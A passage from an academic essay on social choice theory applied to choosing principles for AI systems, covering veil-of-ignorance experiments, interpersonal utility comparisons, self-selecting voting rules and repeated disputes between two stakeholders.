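Weidinger and colleagues attribute the veil's effect mainly to thoughts of fairness. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations of their choices accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged has an obvious reason to mention fairness. The fourth study also weakens this explanation, because the veil still had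 an effect when participants knew that no other human would benefit.

### Known chances and group discussion

None of these experiments reproduced the uncertainty Rawls described. Huang and colleagues told participants their exact chances of being each person, which is close to Harsanyi's version of the veil. Weidinger and colleagues assigned the fields at random and showed participants how each principle would affect them. Frohlich and Oppenheimer hid more, because their groups didn't know which income distributions were available, but students still knew a random draw would decide their place. Most of their groups wanted an income floor, so hiding all the probabilities isn't necessary to make people protect the worst-off.

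A better test would change only what people know about the chances. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, proposes such a test for language models. A model would choose a policy without knowing its position, then with an equal chance of being each person, and then with chances based on group size. Neuman suggests inventing the groups so that the model can't rely on familiar opinions about real ones. Neuman also suggests comparing models before and after the training that makes them helpful, because a model that protects the worst-off might only be repeating language its developers rewarded.

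Group discussion is a less likely explanation for the popularity of a floor. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had to persuade one another, while participants in the studies by Huang and colleagues and Weidinger and colleagues chose alone. But the students' own rankings shortly before the discussion already favoured the floor in most groups. Discussion probably mattered more for the level of the floor, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer describe as the result of bargaining. A group can split the difference between two floors but not between the two principles that Weidinger and colleagues offered.

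### From what people choose to what they ought to choose

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that their results have moral weight because a principle has a claim to be fair if people from different backgrounds reach it by reasoning impartially. In support, they show that participants' social and economic backgrounds did not predict which principle a group chose. But the participants, who were students, still knew who they were and what they believed, and those who favoured redistribution set higher floors. A and B could likewise still disagree behind an experimental veil, but about how high to set the floor.

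An impartial choice also isn't necessarily the right one, since the utilitarian and maximin rules are both impartial. Dworkin's objection to hypothetical agreements doesn't apply to the students, who actually agreed, but A and B weren't part of that agreement. Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments can't settle which principles should govern AI, though they think the evidence can inform the decision.

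Experiments can do more to test the psychological claims in these theories. The North American results supported Rawls's expectation that people behind a veil could agree unanimously, since every group that needed unanimity reached it. He also expected that a utilitarian rule would be harder for its losers to accept than the difference principle would be for the better-off. Weidinger and colleagues collected evidence on this by giving participants a new field after the game and asking which principle they would choose for another round. Some now had a selfish reason to switch, because their original principle would no longer help them.

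| Original principle, second study | Kept it, chosen behind the veil | Kept it, chosen knowing their field |
|---|---|---|
| Help the disadvantaged | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

People who had chosen behind the veil to help the disadvantaged were much more likely to keep their principle when it put them at a disadvantage. B could cite this as evidence that an agreement on maximin would last longer than one on the utilitarian rule. A could answer that people who choose to help the disadvantaged may care more about fairness to begin with, and that the extra round was hypothetical, so they lost nothing by keeping their principle.

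## Can utilities be compared by imagining oneself as another person?

Participants in the veil experiments compared incomes, trees or lives saved, which anyone can count. A and B have to compare utilities, and the running example only stipulates that a unit means the same for both. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) distinguish two kinds of comparison that this stipulation provides. A level comparison is a claim that one person is better off than another, such as that they themselves are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was. A unit comparison is a claim about the size of gains and losses, such as that a child in a malarial region gains more from a mosquito net than a donor loses by giving $5. Maximin relies on level comparisons, and the utilitarian rule relies on unit comparisons.

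Greaves and Lederman think some comparisons of both sorts are obviously true. But if people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer, it is hard to say what makes these comparisons true. A's and B's preferences are separate rankings, and nothing in either links it to the other. Rawls avoided the problem by comparing primary goods, but a rule that uses utilities needs an answer.

### How the rate of exchange affects each rule

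Suppose one of B's units is worth k of A's, so that k = 1 on the stipulated scale. Changing k has the same effect as changing B's weight in Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, so the utilitarian choice again switches from the permissive to the intermediate specification at k = 1.5, and to the strict one at k = 2.

Maximin selects the point where x = ky. A higher k makes B count as better off at every point, so the selected point shifts in A's favour. All results below are in the original units.

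| k | Utilitarian | Maximin | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (9, 1) | (2.4, 4.8) | (6, 3) |
| 1 | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | (6, 3) |
| 1.75 | (6, 3) | (5.6, 3.2) | (6, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 6) | (7, 7/3) | (6, 3) |

Raising k from 1 to 3 gives B everything it wants under the utilitarian rule, but under maximin B loses 5/3 of a unit. If the parties knew which rule would apply, B would have a reason to claim very strong feelings about AI systems under the utilitarian rule and to understate them under maximin. The Nash result, as before, does not depend on the units.

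The result is more sensitive to k at some values than at others. If A and B could agree only that k is between 1.6 and 1.9, the utilitarian rule would still select the intermediate specification. If lotteries were impossible, maximin would select it for any k below 6. A rough comparison may therefore be enough, provided there is some way to make one.

### Extended sympathy

Kenneth Arrow used the term "extended sympathy" for the judgement that it is better to be one person in one situation than another person in another. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had used such judgements in 1966 to define a principle for grading outcomes. It ranks one outcome above another if the best-off and worst-off positions are both at least as good and one of them is better. With k = 1, the principle rules out the strict specification, because its positions are worth 6 and 0, compared with 6 and 3 for the intermediate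 one. It cannot rank (9, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 4), because moving from each to the next improves the worse position but harms the better one.

Suppes let judges apply their own tastes to other people's positions. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, objected in 1970 that judges should take on the tastes of the person whose position they imagine, as Harsanyi's chooser does.

In a 1978 paper that expanded one from 1977, Arrow explained why he thought such judgements made sense. The Spanish translation, *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (Arrow, 2014), points out that people can prefer options that nobody can have. For example, people who are ill prefer to be well even if no cure exists. Arrow proposes adding everything that affects a person's satisfaction to the list of goods, including the ability to appreciate wine as well as the wine itself. Nobody can transfer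 this ability to someone else, but people can still prefer to have it. With a complete list, Arrow thought, everyone should have the same utility function, and people would differ only in which goods they have.

He ended the paper with two doubts. The first was that the theory requires everyone to make the same comparison, but someone who has never had a certain inner quality has to guess what it adds to a life, and may judge it differently from a person who has it. He also felt that reducing people to lists of qualities denied their individuality, though he was not sure he could defend this feeling.

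### What each comparison permits

Suppose for now that a planner can make such comparisons reliably. In *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) worked out which rules the planner could then use. They assume that the planner respects unanimous preferences and ranks any two outcomes using only people's utilities in those two. They also require the ranking to stay the same under any rescaling of utilities that preserves the comparisons the planner can make.

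| What the planner can compare | Rule |
|---|---|
| Nothing between people | One person dictates the ranking |
| Gains but not levels | Utilitarian |
| Levels but not gains | Leximin |

Leximin is maximin with Rawls's tie-breaking rule. The last two results also assume that the planner ignores people's names. The leximin result further requires that people who are indifferent between all the outcomes do not affect the ranking, and that the rule does not always favour the best-off.

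The running example shows why comparing levels alone leads to such an extreme rule. Suppose the planner must choose between (9, 1) and (6, 3) and knows only the order of the four numbers. B is worse off than A in both outcomes, and they disagree about which is better. Replacing each number by its square root preserves the order but changes the totals from 10 and 9 to 4 and about 4.18, so (6, 3) now has the larger total. Which total is larger therefore depends on information that the planner doesn't have. Every conflict in which the same party is worse off in both outcomes has this same order, so the planner can't tell such conflicts apart and must always side with the worse-off party or always with the better-off one.

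The economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Steven Strasnick independently showed how to extend this two-person case to leximin for a group of any size. They assumed that when two people disagree and everyone else is indifferent, the worse-off person's preference prevails. Arrow noticed that comparing levels gives no more support to this assumption than to its opposite, so concern for the worst-off has to be assumed separately. He also doubted that comparing levels was enough. If future generations will be richer than the present one, maximin forbids any saving on their behalf, however productive the investment.

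The Nash rule does not require comparing different people's utilities, yet it makes nobody a dictator. The first row of the table does not apply to it because its ranking of two outcomes also depends on a third, the disagreement point, and d'Aspremont and Gevers's conditions do not allow that dependence.

D'Aspremont and Gevers think that a planner who can compare anything between people can naturally compare both levels and gains, so both maximin and the utilitarian rule are available. On that view, knowing which comparisons people can make does not settle the dispute between the two rules. The question of which comparisons are possible also arises when a group's welfare defines what an AI system should do. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) call an agent aligned if it maximises expected social welfare over time, and they note that the form of the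 welfare function depends mostly on which comparisons between people are meaningful.

### The similarity postulate

Harsanyi needed everyone to make the same comparisons, or each person behind the veil might use a different k. His similarity postulate was the assumption that people's basic reactions would be much the same after allowing for differences in taste, upbringing and so on. He argued that preferences have causes. If one person prefers adventure and another prefers quiet, something in their genes or their history explains the difference. Harsanyi proposed including these causes in the description of each life. People would then compare a life of adventure, together with a taste for adventure and the history that produced it, with a quiet life described just as fully. He thought they would all make the same choice, because the same psychological laws apply to everyone.

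Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this confuses what someone's preferences are about with what makes them have those preferences. He imagines a person who cares more about comfort and less about excitement as they get older. At age t, their utility from c units of comfort and e units of excitement is

U = (t/100)·log c + (1 − t/100)·log e

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U rises from about 3.81 at age 30 to 3.93 at age 60, but this does not mean that the person likes getting older. Dividing the formula by t/100 gives another that represents the same preferences at each age, and its value falls from about 12.70 to 6.55. Age determines which preferences the person has, and neither formula shows whether they want to be older.

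Harsanyi's universal function has the same defect. Given all the causes of a person's preferences, it yields the preferences that anyone with that history would have. But this gives a separate ranking for each history, with no common scale for comparing them.

Broome compares being an academic with being a financial adviser. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values, because he values contributing to knowledge. He knows that he would care less about knowledge as a financial adviser, but he makes the comparison with the values he has now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Similarly, A could learn exactly which experiences made B cautious about AI systems and still think that a life spent approving routine decisions is a poor one, even for someone who likes it.

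Broome finds a better argument for agreement mixed in with the causal one. If A imagines having all of B's characteristics, nothing of A remains, so that life would be exactly as good for A as it is for B. The right answer about how good the life is therefore cannot depend on who is asking. Broome accepts this, but denies that people's preferences must match the right answer. At most, the argument shows that rational and well-informed people would agree. Broome doubts even that, because the academic and the adviser give different weights to knowledge and comfort without either being irrational or misinformed. He suspects that some pairs of lives have no correct ranking.

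This seems decisive against the causal argument, but it doesn't show that comparisons are impossible. Broome (1998) is sure that some are true. In *Extended preferences*, he concludes that economists should give up the view that preferences are the only evidence of well-being.

### Can preferences still supply the comparison?

Greaves and Lederman defend extended preferences against one objection before rejecting them for another reason. The legal scholar Matthew Adler had asked what it could mean for one person, Makena, to prefer being another, Laurence, since she cannot be identical to him. Greaves and Lederman answer with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who noticed a trail of sugar in a supermarket and looked for the shopper responsible. He straightened the sack in his trolley only when he realised that he was making the mess. Beliefs about oneself can therefore differ from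 beliefs about a person with one's name, and so can preferences. Makena can prefer being Laurence in this sense while knowing who she is, so she needs no veil of ignorance.

The difficulty arises when these preferences differ. Harsanyi's model requires a chooser who imagines being B to rank B's prospects exactly as B does, a condition he called the principle of acceptance. Greaves and Lederman borrow Broome's characters Olga, who values academic achievement, and Neil, who values high earnings. Olga may think so little of a banker's ambitions that she wants them frustrated even in a life where they are her own. She would then rather be an academic who longs to be a banker than a banker who got what he wanted. Her preference may be strange, but it is consistent, and learning more about banking need not change it.

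If people can disagree in this way, comparisons based on their preferences can run in a circle. Suppose A and B each prefer outcome w to outcome z for themselves. Suppose both would also rather be A in z than B in w, and rather be B in z than A in w. Respecting everyone's view of their own life, as well as the comparisons on which both agree, gives this ranking:

A in w > A in z > B in w > B in z > A in w

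Greaves and Lederman consider two ways a defender of extended preferences could block such cases by requiring more of a rational person. The first is to require people's preferences to follow the facts about who is better off wherever there are such facts. Then, if rational people disagreed about two lives, there could be no fact about which is better. In a large population someone will disagree about almost any pair, so almost no comparisons between people would remain. For example, if a single rational person thought education harmful, an educated life could not count as better than an otherwise identical uneducated one.

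Alternatively, the defender could require rational people to match the facts completely, so that they all agree. But those facts are supposed to come from rational preferences. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because a rational person believes it, and then defining a rational person as someone who believes the truths of arithmetic. What Robert would rationally prefer could also depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no interest in her.

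Adler's own solution, in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014), treats a comparison between two people's lives as a judgement about which of them is better off. Greaves and Lederman reply that this abandons the attempt to explain well-being by preferences alone. That objection matters for a theory of well-being, but less for A and B, who could use a shared judgement about k whatever its basis. But they may not share one. If A judges that k = 1 and B judges that k = 2.5, the utilitarian rule selects A's favourite specification using A's value of k, and B's favourite using B's.

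Perhaps A and B could combine their different comparisons into one. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman show that this runs into a problem like the one in Arrow's impossibility theorem. They recommend rules that give up Arrow's independence condition, so that the comparison between two lives may depend on how people rank other lives. A and B would then have to choose a rule for combining their comparisons before they had the utilities that their original rule aggregates.

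In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) accepts that many pairs of lives have no ranking and models comparisons as an incomplete ordering. This is a more promising reply to the worry about incomparability, because A and B can settle their own choice by narrowing k far enough, without ranking every pair of lives. But if their judgements of k range from 1 to 2.5, any of the three specifications could still have the largest total.

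### Taking the scale from the options

Greaves and Lederman suggest two alternatives. One treats the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people, as parents do when they say one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. The other builds a common scale from the structure of each person's preferences.

Gonczarowski and Segev (2026), in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, construct a scale of this second sort to measure how far an outcome falls short of the best one for the group, without assuming a disagreement point or any comparison between people. Their six axioms allow only one measure, apart from the choice of an overall unit. Among other things, the axioms require the measure to treat people alike and to give a lottery the average score of its possible results. The measure divides each person's utility by its range over the Pareto frontier, which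 is the difference between that person's highest and lowest utility there, and then adds the results.

In the running example, A's utility ranges from 0 to 9 along the frontier and B's from 1 to 6. Dividing A's utility by its range of 9 and B's by its range of 5 sets k = 9/5. The intermediate specification then has the largest total, about 1.27 against 1.2 for each of the others. The earlier application of relative utilitarianism to A and B used B's range from the disagreement point, which set k = 1.5 and made the intermediate and permissive specifications tie.

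This method gives a definite answer that neither party can change by describing its feelings differently, but it makes the comparison depend on which options are available. If the permissive specification became impossible, the ranges would be 6 for A and 3 for B, and k would rise to 2. Each of B's units would then be worth two of A's, although neither party had changed. The method may be a fair way to give each party equal influence over a particular dispute, but it is not evidence of who would gain more well-being.

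### Do gambles measure well-being?

Even if k is correct, each party's utilities may not measure that party's well-being. Sen raised this objection against Harsanyi in 1976, and the economist John Weymark developed it in 1991. A's utilities of 6 and 9 represent which gambles A would accept, and those choices may also reflect A's attitude to risk. So it doesn't follow that the intermediate specification gives A two thirds as much well-being as the permissive one.

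Suppose that for both parties utility is the square of well-being. They accept the same gambles as before, but their well-being is now given by the square roots used earlier: (3, 1) under the permissive specification, for a total of 4, and about (2.45, 1.73) under the intermediate one, for a total of 4.18. Harsanyi's chooser still picks the permissive specification because it has the highest average utility, even though the intermediate one produces more well-being. If utility is instead the square root of well-being, adding utilities gives extra weight to gains for people who have less. In both cases the chooser maximises the sum of utilities, which differs from the sum of well-being that utilitarians usually have in mind.

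Given this objection, A must show that choices between gambles measure how good things are before defending the choice to B on the grounds that the permissive specification does the most good in total. The objection doesn't show that someone behind Harsanyi's veil would choose differently.

Daskal describes two ways of defending Harsanyi. Broome argues that the utilities revealed by rational choices under risk should be treated as measures of a person's good. We have no obvious independent way of telling whether one improvement in someone's life is exactly twice as large as another, and gambles at least give that comparison a definite meaning. Weymark and others doubt that this is the right meaning. The philosopher Mathias Risse, following a suggestion of Weymark's, instead bases well-being on idealised desires, so he does not need people's actual preferences to measure it. Broome's defence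 is reasonable for a single person, but it leaves k open, because A and B could both accept that gambles measure their own well-being and still disagree about whose units are larger.

### Standards that evolve

Binmore agrees that comparisons need something beyond the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, but he thinks theorists beg the question when they simply declare that utility scales have a meaning beyond people's choices. His later work, including *Natural Justice* (2005), treats standards of comparison as products of social evolution. He calls a preference between being A in one situation and being B in another an empathetic preference. People acquire these preferences from their society, much as they learn its language, and use them when they settle everyday disputes by imagining themselves in each other's place. On this account, A and B can share a value of k because they grew up with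 the same customs, even if no deeper fact makes that value correct.

Binmore uses this idea to explain when a veil of ignorance leads to Harsanyi's result and when it leads to one closer to Rawls's. Suppose A and B share the value k = 1 and reach an agreement behind the veil. If an outside authority will enforce whatever they agree, they choose (9, 1), since each expects 5 from it. If nobody will enforce it, the agreement must still hold after the veil is lifted. Under (9, 1), the person who turns out to be B gets only 1 and would do better to demand a return to the veil and a new draw. Only an agreement that makes both positions equally good removes this incentive, so they choose (4, 4). Each then expects one unit less than under the enforced agreement.

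Binmore's argument makes Rawls's worry about the strains of commitment more precise, but it also limits his conclusion. Harsanyi assumes people are bound by the choice they made behind the veil. If a court or a regulator could hold A and B to their agreement, Binmore's argument would support the utilitarian result. It supports equal gains only where the parties must enforce the agreement themselves.

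The value of k can also change. Binmore argues that, over time, people will adopt whatever empathetic preferences serve their own interests, until nobody could gain by adopting different ones. The utilitarian and egalitarian results then both coincide with the Nash solution. In the running example this happens at k = 2. Equal gains on that scale mean x = 2y, which gives (6, 3). The weighted total x + 2y is 12 everywhere on the line from (6, 3) to the strict specification, so (6, 3) is also tied for best under the utilitarian rule.

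If Binmore is right, a standard of fairness that has had time to adapt to a dispute gives the parties only what they would have got by bargaining. It changes the outcome when they apply it to a new problem, such as a specification for an AI system, before it has adapted. But a standard that A and B inherited would partly reflect how much power people like them had in earlier disputes. Anyone who thinks that comparisons of well-being can be true or false could therefore accept Binmore's explanation of why A and B agree on k and still think their value of k is wrong.

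## Do parties who foresee the results simply back the rule that favours them?

Even if A and B never agree on how to compare their utilities, each can work out what every rule would give it. In *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, Koray and Slinko define outcome-induced preferences, under which a party ranks rule F above rule G exactly when it prefers the option F would choose to the one G would choose. A party with such preferences ignores everything else about a rule, including whether it is fair. It also needs complete information, because nobody can tell what a rule would choose without knowing what everyone wants.

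The economist Nicolas Houy makes the opposite assumption, that people judge rules only by their intrinsic qualities. Someone might then object to dictatorship even if they would be the dictator. Koray and Slinko accept that such objections matter but don't think people completely ignore immediate results. If only results count, A and B remain deadlocked. Adding more parties produces majorities, but it doesn't always help.

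### Voting on the rule

Suppose three other stakeholders, D, E and F, must choose one of three specifications. They cannot use lotteries, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree.

| Chosen by | D | E | F | Sum | Product | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian rule | 10 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Nash rule | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 | 90 | 3 |
| Maximin rule | 4 | 4 | 5 | 13 | 80 | 4 |

D and F prefer the utilitarian rule to the Nash rule, D and E prefer the Nash rule to maximin, and E and F prefer maximin to the utilitarian rule. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle in which each rule loses to one of the others.

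If the group votes on two rules and then puts the winner against the third, the rule left out of the first vote always wins. D would want to start with Nash against maximin, because Nash would win that vote and then lose to the utilitarian rule. E and F would each want a different order, so the three would argue about that instead of the rule.

### Rules that choose themselves

One might at least rule out any rule that would not choose itself. Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, studied rules that pick one option from people's rankings. Such a rule is self-selective if it picks itself when people rank it against other rules by their results, with ties broken in whatever way helps the rule get picked. It is universally self-selective if this holds for all preferences people might have and for every finite set of rival rules.

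The Borda count can select another rule over itself when voters judge rules by their results. In an example from Koray and Slinko, two voters rank five options a, b, c, d, e, and a third ranks them e, b, c, d, a. With four points for a first place and none for a last, b wins with 9 points to a's 8. If the voters then use the Borda count to choose between that rule and a dictatorship of the first voter, who would pick a, the dictatorship wins because two of the three voters prefer a to b.

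A dictatorship chooses itself from every set of rival rules, because no other rule can give the dictator a better result. Koray proved that, with three or more options, it is the only rule that does so among those that ignore the options' names and pick any option that everyone ranks first. This is because a rule that always chooses itself must satisfy Arrow's independence condition, and Arrow's theorem then leaves only dictatorship.

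Koray and Slinko think this test is too strong, because it compares a rule with rivals that no society would consider using. They tried admitting only rivals that always choose a Pareto-optimal option. A Pareto-optimal rule can then pass in only one new way, by choosing the Pareto-optimal option that a particular person likes least. In a large group, that option depends on everybody's preferences. With only A and B, however, the Pareto-optimal option that A likes least is B's favourite, so the new rule makes B a dictator.

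Koray's theorem shows that self-selection is almost impossible for rules that use only rankings. The utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules use utilities and always pass this test, since each selects its own result whatever the other rules choose. Self-selection therefore can't settle the choice between the utilitarian rule and maximin. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule passes in the running example only if the parties keep counting their largest possible gains as 9 and 6. If they count only the best of the four rules' results, 9 and 4, the Nash result gives them two thirds and three quarters of their largest gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky result gives them four sevenths and six sevenths. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would then select the Nash result.

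### Rules that survive an amendment

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) study groups that vote on whether to replace the status quo. In their model, a voting rule is the number of votes that a change needs. A rule is self-stable if no other rule could get enough votes under the existing rule to replace it.

When people already know how they will vote on a proposal, a vote on the rule makes no difference. Suppose a change needs six votes out of ten. If seven people favour the proposal, only three would support a new rule that blocked it. If five favour it, they would like to reduce the requirement to five, but changing the rule also takes six votes. Barberà and Jackson therefore consider votes on rules held before anyone knows what the proposals will be. Each person has some probability of favouring a change and wants to be on the winning side as often as possible.

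If this probability is the same for everyone and the group has an odd number of members, majority rule is the only self-stable rule. This holds even if everyone is 99% likely to oppose any change. However a vote splits, each person is more likely to be in the larger camp than in the smaller one, so each wants the larger camp to win and has no reason to require more than a majority.

When voters have unequal probabilities of favouring a change, there may be no self-stable rule. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of five voters have a 1/2 chance of favouring a change, and the other two have chances of 3/8 and 3/16. The first three want a change to require two votes, the fourth wants three, and the fifth wants four. If two votes are enough, the fourth and fifth voters can raise the requirement to three, and the first three can then lower it back to two. The remaining rules aren't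 self-stable either.

A separate rule for amendments can prevent this. If a group uses majority rule for ordinary decisions and requires unanimity to change that rule, the arrangement is stable whatever the probabilities. Requiring two thirds for amendments does not always work, and an amendment rule weaker than the rule it protects makes change more likely. Californian school bonds used to need two thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could alter that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters reduced it to 55%.

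If A and B could change the rule only by unanimous agreement, they would keep whichever of the four rules they adopted first, because every switch hurts one of them. The party who benefited from that rule would keep the benefit, so the rule's stability is no reason for the other party to accept it.

Barberà and Jackson consider only rules that count everyone's vote equally. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* drops this restriction, and majority rule becomes much less secure. Suppose that three voters are each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of one another. Under majority rule, a voter loses only when both others disagree with them, so each gets their way 3/4 of the time. Now suppose a new rule would let either of the first two voters pass a proposal alone. Each of these two would get every change they wanted but could avoid an unwanted change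 only when the other also opposed it, so they would still get their way 3/4 of the time. Since they are indifferent between the two rules, they might vote for the new one, and their two votes are enough to adopt it. The first voter could then pass a further proposal alone to become dictator.

The paper considers rules that respect unanimity and never reject a proposal because more people support it. It proves that only a dictatorship among them is safe from such changes when voters are unbiased and independent and may vote either way when indifferent. The result depends heavily on how indifferent voters behave. If they always vote to keep the existing rule, a majority vote among three members is stable whatever expectations the voters share, and so is a rule that gives one member a veto but requires that member to have another member's support to pass a proposal.

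Voters who think further ahead may also reject a change that would later lead to something worse. In calculations for groups of four and five, this foresight made more rules stable, including some with a higher product of the voters' chances of getting their way. The paper expresses more doubt about separate amendment rules, because ordinary votes decide budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and whoever controls these can leave the amendment rule with no practical effect.

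### When the regress stops

Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Social Mechanism Design*, argue that an infinite regress should not be a problem in practice, because people's preferences over rules for choosing rules have limited complexity and a coherent structure. Suzuki and Horita (2017), in *Plurality, borda count, or anti-plurality*, identify cases where going up a level makes the choice of rule irrelevant.

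In their example, 14 people choose among a, b and c using one of three scoring rules. Plurality gives an option one point for each first place. The Borda count adds half a point for each second place, and anti-plurality adds a full point instead. Ten people rank the options a, b, c, and four rank them b, c, a. Option a wins under plurality and Borda, while b wins under anti-plurality because everyone places it first or second.

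The group then uses the same three methods to choose among the three rules. Of the ten who want a, four rank plurality first and Borda second, and six rank Borda first and plurality second. The four who want b rank anti-plurality first and plurality second. Plurality now selects Borda, and the other two methods select plurality. Since plurality and Borda both choose a, the group gets a whichever method it uses at this level, and it has no reason to move to a higher level.

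Suzuki and Horita calculated how often this happens in a very large group whose members are equally likely to hold any ranking of three options. At least two of the three rules disagree about the options in 46.5% of cases, but in 98.2% of all cases the regress can end in a single result. In the remaining 1.8%, each rule produces a different option. People then rank the rules in the same order as the options they produce, so each rule selects itself at every level and the regress never ends.

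Convergence works because once only two results remain, the one more people prefer eventually wins. A and B cannot benefit from this because they prefer different results. D, E and F are in the deadlock that Suzuki and Horita describe, because their three rules give three different results and each rule selects itself. The method helps large groups that have already agreed on a short list of voting rules.

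### Choosing a rule before the disputes arise

Buchanan and Tullock expected more agreement at the constitutional stage because people at that stage don't know which side they will be on. They argue in *Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, that one can judge a voting rule only by its results over a series of issues. Another chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, explains how a self-interested person would choose a rule for such a series.

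This person considers two costs. The first comes from other people's decisions that go against this person's interests. For example, if any resident could order street repairs at the taxpayers' expense, residents would order too many and everyone would pay for them. Requiring more people to agree reduces this cost, which falls to zero under unanimity. But it also increases the second cost, that of reaching a decision, which rises steeply near unanimity because everyone's consent becomes essential and each person can hold out for most of the gain. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. It may require near-unanimity for changes to property rights, where a bad decision could be ruinous, and much less agreement for ordinary public services.

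Unlike Harsanyi's chooser, this person is self-interested and really does not know how future issues will turn out. Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, compared rules by how often a committee member could expect to get their way. Take a committee of three whose members are equally likely to be for or against each proposal. Majority rule gives each member their way 3/4 of the time. If a proposal needs unanimous support, a member who opposes it always gets their way, but one who favours it does so only if both of the others agree:

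½·1 + ½·¼ = 5/8

All three members should therefore prefer majority rule, even if none of them cares about the others. Unanimity protects them from every change they don't want, but it also blocks most of the changes they do want. Rae assumed that every issue matters equally, but a conservative who minds an unwanted change more than a missed opportunity might still prefer unanimity.

### Many disputes between A and B

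The running example includes differences in how much each party cares. Suppose, as in the argument Rawls adapted from Edgeworth, that A and B expect many such disputes and that their roles are assigned at random each time. A gets the stronger role with probability q, which need not be one half. Whoever has the stronger role has A's original utilities, and whoever has the weaker role has B's. Each party now weighs its own gains in one role against its own losses in the other, so neither has to compare its utilities with the other's.

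A's expected utility per dispute under each rule is:

- utilitarian: 9q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 8q
- Nash: 6q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 3q
- Kalai–Smorodinsky: (36/7)q + (24/7)(1 − q) = 24/7 + 12q/7
- maximin: 4q + 4(1 − q) = 4

A prefers the utilitarian rule to maximin if 1 + 8q > 4, or q > 0.375. It prefers the utilitarian rule to Kalai–Smorodinsky if q > 17/44, or about 0.386, and to Nash if 5q > 2, or q > 0.4. The last condition is the strictest, so A ranks the utilitarian rule first whenever q is above 0.4. B gets the stronger role with probability 1 − q, so B ranks the utilitarian rule first whenever 1 − q is above 0.4, or q < 0.6. Both parties therefore rank it first when q is between 0.4 and 0.6.

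| q | A: utilitarian | A: Nash | A: maximin | B: utilitarian | B: Nash | B: maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4 |

Harsanyi's model has the same threshold of 0.4, but q is a fact about the future rather than a moral weight, so A and B can look for evidence about it.

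These figures apply a rule separately to each dispute. If the parties could make a binding agreement about the whole series, the rules would give more similar results. At q = 0.5, the largest average total is 10, and always choosing the permissive specification achieves it, giving each party 5. No other policy matches that total, and none has a larger product or a higher minimum. The division also gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain. All four rules therefore select it. At q = 0.45, the utilitarian and Nash rules both give A 4.6 and B 5.4 on average, while maximin gives each about 4.92. A and B would still have a reason to disagree about the rule, but a much smaller one than in a single dispute.

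### What breaks the agreement

Once a dispute has begun, each party knows its role, so q is in effect 0 or 1 and the original conflict returns. The parties must therefore choose the rule beforehand and keep to it. Even then, results over a short series depend heavily on luck. With q = 0.5 and only one dispute, the utilitarian rule gives each party a 50% chance of ending up with less than the 4 that maximin guarantees. That chance falls to about 19% with five disputes, 11% with 25 and less than 1% with 100. If one dispute mattered more than all the others together, the series would be nearly as risky as a one-off choice. This is close to Rawls's objection that important decisions are neither small nor independent.

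A lasting advantage moves q outside the range. If A always has the stronger role, q is 1, and B already ranks maximin first at q = 0.7. Barberà and Jackson describe a similar split in a group of ten, where six people are 99% likely to favour any change and four are 1% likely to. Under majority rule, the six would vote to lower the requirement to four votes. Only a requirement of seven or eight votes is self-stable.

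People can also gain an advantage by voting together. Rae notes that each member of a committee of five gets their way 11/16 of the time under majority rule. If three of them agree to vote as a bloc, following the majority among themselves, each of the three gets their way 12/16 of the time. The other two can no longer affect the result, so each of them gets their way only 1/2 of the time.

Agreement also depends on how likely each party thinks it is to get the stronger role. If each puts its own chance above 0.4, both rank the utilitarian rule first, even if the two estimates add up to more than 1. If A and B are both overconfident, they will readily agree on this rule, and at least one of them may regret it. If both are pessimistic and each puts its own chance below one third, both rank maximin first.

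Private information is harder to deal with. Suppose that maximin is already in force, that A knows q, and that B knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. B would expect 5 from the utilitarian rule, which is better than the 4 it gets under maximin. But A gains from proposing a switch only if q is above 0.375, and q then averages 0.6875. Given the proposal, B should therefore expect only 9 − 8·0.6875 = 3.5 from the utilitarian rule, so it should refuse. Refusing leaves both parties worse off whenever q is near one half. If B could verify that q lay between 0.4 and 0.6, it would have no reason to suspect A's proposal, so A may have to share its evidence about future disputes before B will accept the rule.

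## Is it easier to agree on fairness axioms than on a rule?

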